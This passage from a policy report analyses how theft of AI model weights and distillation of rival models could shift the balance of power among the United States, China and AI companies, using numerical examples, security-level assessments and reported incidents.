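Suppose A, B and C have 60, 25 and 15 units, so that A is predominant. If B copies A's strength in full, they have 60, 60 and 15. A still has its 60 units, but its share of the total has fallen from 60 to 44 per cent. By the author's calculation, all three are now essential. C may gain the most, although it had no part in the theft, because A could previously destroy it at will and now A and B each need it against the other.

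B can bring A down to exactly half of the total by copying only 20 units of capability, which would give B 45. Taking 10 units from A would have been enough, because a transfer also weakens A.

If power is a single quantity, a full copy always makes a system of three stable in this sense. The thief and the leader are then equal, so each has less than half of the total as long as the third actor has any power. A full copy does not guarantee stability among four actors. Suppose A, B, C and D have 120, 80, 60 and 40 units, as in Niou and Ordeshook's investment example. The table shows whether the system passes the earlier test, that the largest and smallest actors together must have at least half of the total, after another actor copies A. The calculations are this report's own.

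| Who copies A | Units of A, B, C and D | Largest plus smallest | Half of the total | Dispensable actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120, 80, 60, 40 | 160 | 150 | None |
| B | 120, 120, 60, 40 | 160 | 170 | D |
| C | 120, 80, 120, 40 | 160 | 180 | D |
| D | 120, 80, 60, 120 | 180 | 190 | C |
| B, C and D | 120 each | 240 | 240 | None |

The same thing happens if two of the three copy A, since the one left out becomes dispensable. So all four actors are essential only if nobody copies the leader or everybody does. When B alone copies A, D's position gets worse even though its resources haven't changed. D also can't protect itself by transferring resources to A, because A would need another 50 units to reach half and D has only 40.

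D's position therefore depends on what B does with the stolen model. If B keeps it secret, D is dispensable. If B publishes the weights, C and D can catch up too, and all four are essential again, though only barely. A small power may have more to fear from a private theft than from a public leak, if it considers only the balance of power and not who else might download the model.

### Thieves with too few chips

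Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the data centres to run it, so a better approximation of power may be the model's capability (how much useful work it does per chip) multiplied by the number of chips its owner can run it on.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74 per cent and China's at 14, close to Segal's figures. If American models also do 1.9 times as much work per chip, the advantage calculated earlier for a four-month lead, the United States is 10 times as powerful as China. If China then steals the best American model, the ratio falls to 5.3. The theft nearly doubles China's power, but China would still need a fivefold increase to catch up, which could come only from more chips or better models of its own.

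More generally, if every rival steals the best model, each actor's share of power comes to equal its share of the chips. A leader with more than half of the chips therefore stays predominant however often its models are stolen. If A's 60 units consist mostly of chips, the theft from A shifts power less than it first appeared to.

A thief with many chips, however, can become predominant by copying a better model. Suppose A has 20 chips and a capability of 3, B has 50 chips and a capability of 1, and C has 30 chips and a capability of 1. Their power is 60, 50 and 30, and all three are essential. If B copies A's model, its power rises to 150 out of a total of 240, and it becomes predominant. The simpler calculation could not produce this result because it allowed a thief, at best, to equal its victim. So the most dangerous thief is probably an actor with a lot of computing capacity and a mediocre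 model.

A stolen model also goes out of date. If the leader's software quality doubles every 4.5 months and the thief's takes nine months to double because it has fewer chips for research, the leader's software will be twice as good as the thief's nine months after the theft. That puts the thief roughly back where it started, unless it can steal the next model too.

Multiplying capability by chips may still understate the value of some thefts. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret, such as a better way to train a model, is often only a few sentences long, and that researchers who change jobs carry such secrets in their heads. A single discovery can also matter on its own. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI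 companies threaten current encryption. A state that stole such a discovery might be able to read years of intercepted messages, and would probably need far fewer chips to do so than to run millions of copies of a model.

### Reasons to hide, hurry or strike

The prospect of theft reduces the reward for being ahead. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units, and A can invest to raise its own to 60. If nobody copies it, its share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If both rivals copy it, all three have a third each, and they would have had a third each if A had invested nothing. With a probability q that both rivals copy A, the investment therefore raises A's expected share by

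10 × (1 − q) percentage points.

A still has 60 units instead of 40, which may be reason enough to invest if it wants to be rich and not just strong. But copying can also reduce a company's profits. American developers spend billions on training, which they hope to earn back through subscriptions and paid access. Just Security argues that Chinese companies undermine this when they extract a model's abilities and release the result for free.

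A smaller reward has some benefit. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when winning is worth less to them. If everyone expected every breakthrough to leak within weeks, they would gain less by cutting corners to reach it first.

Leaders can respond to the threat with secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to tell how far behind they are. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing training methods would give rivals what they would otherwise have to steal. But Toner warns against using trade secrets as an excuse to withhold information about risk. She most wants companies to disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are adequate, and how far AI has automated their own research. Little of this information would help a rival build a better model. Toner also wants protection for whistleblowers.

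A leader that expects a theft also has a motive for preventive war. If B copies A's capabilities, the division of power changes from 60, 25 and 15 to 60, 60 and 15, and A's share falls by about 16 percentage points. If A's chance of defeating both rivals equals its share, this loss exceeds the threshold for preventive war of about 11 points used earlier. If a single attempted theft has only an even chance of success, the expected loss is about 8 points and A should prefer peace. Better security could therefore prevent a war even if it stopped only half of all attempts.

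Short of war, A could sabotage B's data centres or rush to use its lead before losing it, which would leave less time for safety tests. If B keeps quiet about the theft, A may attack, believing that B still has 25 units. If B reveals what it has, it may deter A but will also invite retaliation.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, illustrates several of these reactions. China steals the weights of an American company's best model early in 2027. The company tightens its security, and the US president approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage. China remains at a disadvantage because it has fewer chips. These events follow the same logic as the calculations above, but a story is not evidence that governments would behave this way.

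For the rivals of a fast-growing leader, however, theft may be an alternative to war. If the leader is unwilling to hand over some of its new strength, as in Fearon's account of compensation, rivals may steal it instead, with a similar effect on the balance of power.

### No confirmed theft of weights so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a successful thief has every reason to stay silent, and the victim may not notice the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. If there were a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody stole a leading model, and half of such thefts became public, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of hearing about none in three years.

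Thieves have certainly taken other things from AI companies, and Toner lists three cases. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI in September with the help of Anthropic's Claude. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that Anthropic accidentally leaked source code, not weights, when a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of its programming tool, Claude Code.

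A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights defined the five security levels usually used to measure protection. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 are for defence against governments. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which considers how the US government would respond to a theft of weights, quotes the RAND report's warning that a thief could sometimes use a full model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

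On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still no higher than level 3. Faisal's summary places both at or just below it, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, but in its August risk report Anthropic itself treated the most sophisticated state attackers as "out of scope" for its safeguards. The company added that no leading developer could yet keep them out.

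Companies and governments are trying to improve security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. But former officials told a congressional committee in July that the agencies themselves had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Bengio and colleagues expect some improvements to be quick, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. If AI progress continues at its present pace, several generations of models will appear before that work is finished. Any analysis of the balance between a few AI powers should therefore allow for theft by a determined state, even though nobody has confirmed one yet.

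### Distillation as a partial copy

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is slower than stealing weights and copies less. It also has ordinary uses. Google, for example, makes its smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a later letter, it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day, to operators linked to Alibaba alone (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

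On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* interprets this as tacit encouragement without direction from Beijing.

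China rejects the accusations. A spokesman for its embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek had said earlier that its V3 model learned from ordinary web data and that the company had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement does not rule out unintentional use, since the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text.

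### How much distillation helps

It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported it separately. It is much less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The three agencies believe that distillation made training significantly faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek extracted.

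Part of the agencies' evidence is inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and the two American models came out that August and September. They can only have contributed to later versions, so the list does not show how much the original R1 relied on distillation.

Toner thinks that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. It can speed up or replace some stages of training, especially the production of training data, but a developer still needs its own model, chips and engineers. Toner also considers Chinese researchers innovative. Just Security supports stronger action against the companies than Toner does, but agrees that outsiders can hardly measure the gain, which probably depends on the capability a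 company wants and how skilfully it uses the data.

Counting the exchanges does not settle the question. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced 1,000 words, they would total about 29 billion words, or 0.6 per cent of a training collection of 5 trillion words. But a worked solution to a hard programming problem can be far more useful to a developer than the same number of words from an average web page.

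The size of the gap between Chinese and American models is also weak evidence of how much distillation contributes. Just Security puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months, longer than the more recent estimates of three or four. Osmonbekov (2026) likewise describes the gap as narrowing. Distillation could be one reason, but so could better research, more chips or other laboratories publishing their methods.

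Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, suggested in April that the copied abilities might not last. In a memo summarized in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he argued that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models as American defences improve. Cutting off distillation could show how much Chinese development depends on it. If distillation is the core of that development, new models should improve noticeably more slowly, but if Toner is right, they should keep improving at nearly the same pace.

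The answer matters because a partial copy may not be enough to change the balance of power. In the system of 60, 25 and 15, B has to close 57 per cent of its gap with A before A stops being predominant. If distillation closes only a quarter of the gap, B has about 34 units and A still has 55 per cent of the total. In the system of 120, 80, 60 and 40, D becomes dispensable once B has closed more than half of its gap with A. A distilling company also needs a better model to learn from, so distillation by itself is more likely to keep a follower close than to put it in the lead.

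Defenses against distillation have drawbacks. A company that keeps its best model private earns nothing from it. Toner expects that blocking suspicious accounts would also block some legitimate customers. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but this would give worse answers to ordinary users suspected by mistake.

Just Security wants the US government to impose penalties instead, because Chinese companies now gain much from distillation and risk almost nothing. It proposes starting with export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then sanctioning the individuals involved and limiting the cloud services that American companies can sell to the developers, and finally freezing the developers' assets if they do not stop. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare minerals, and in September it threatened unspecified "countermeasures"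 if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). If China retaliated, the two governments would be punishing each other over a gain in capability that neither can measure.
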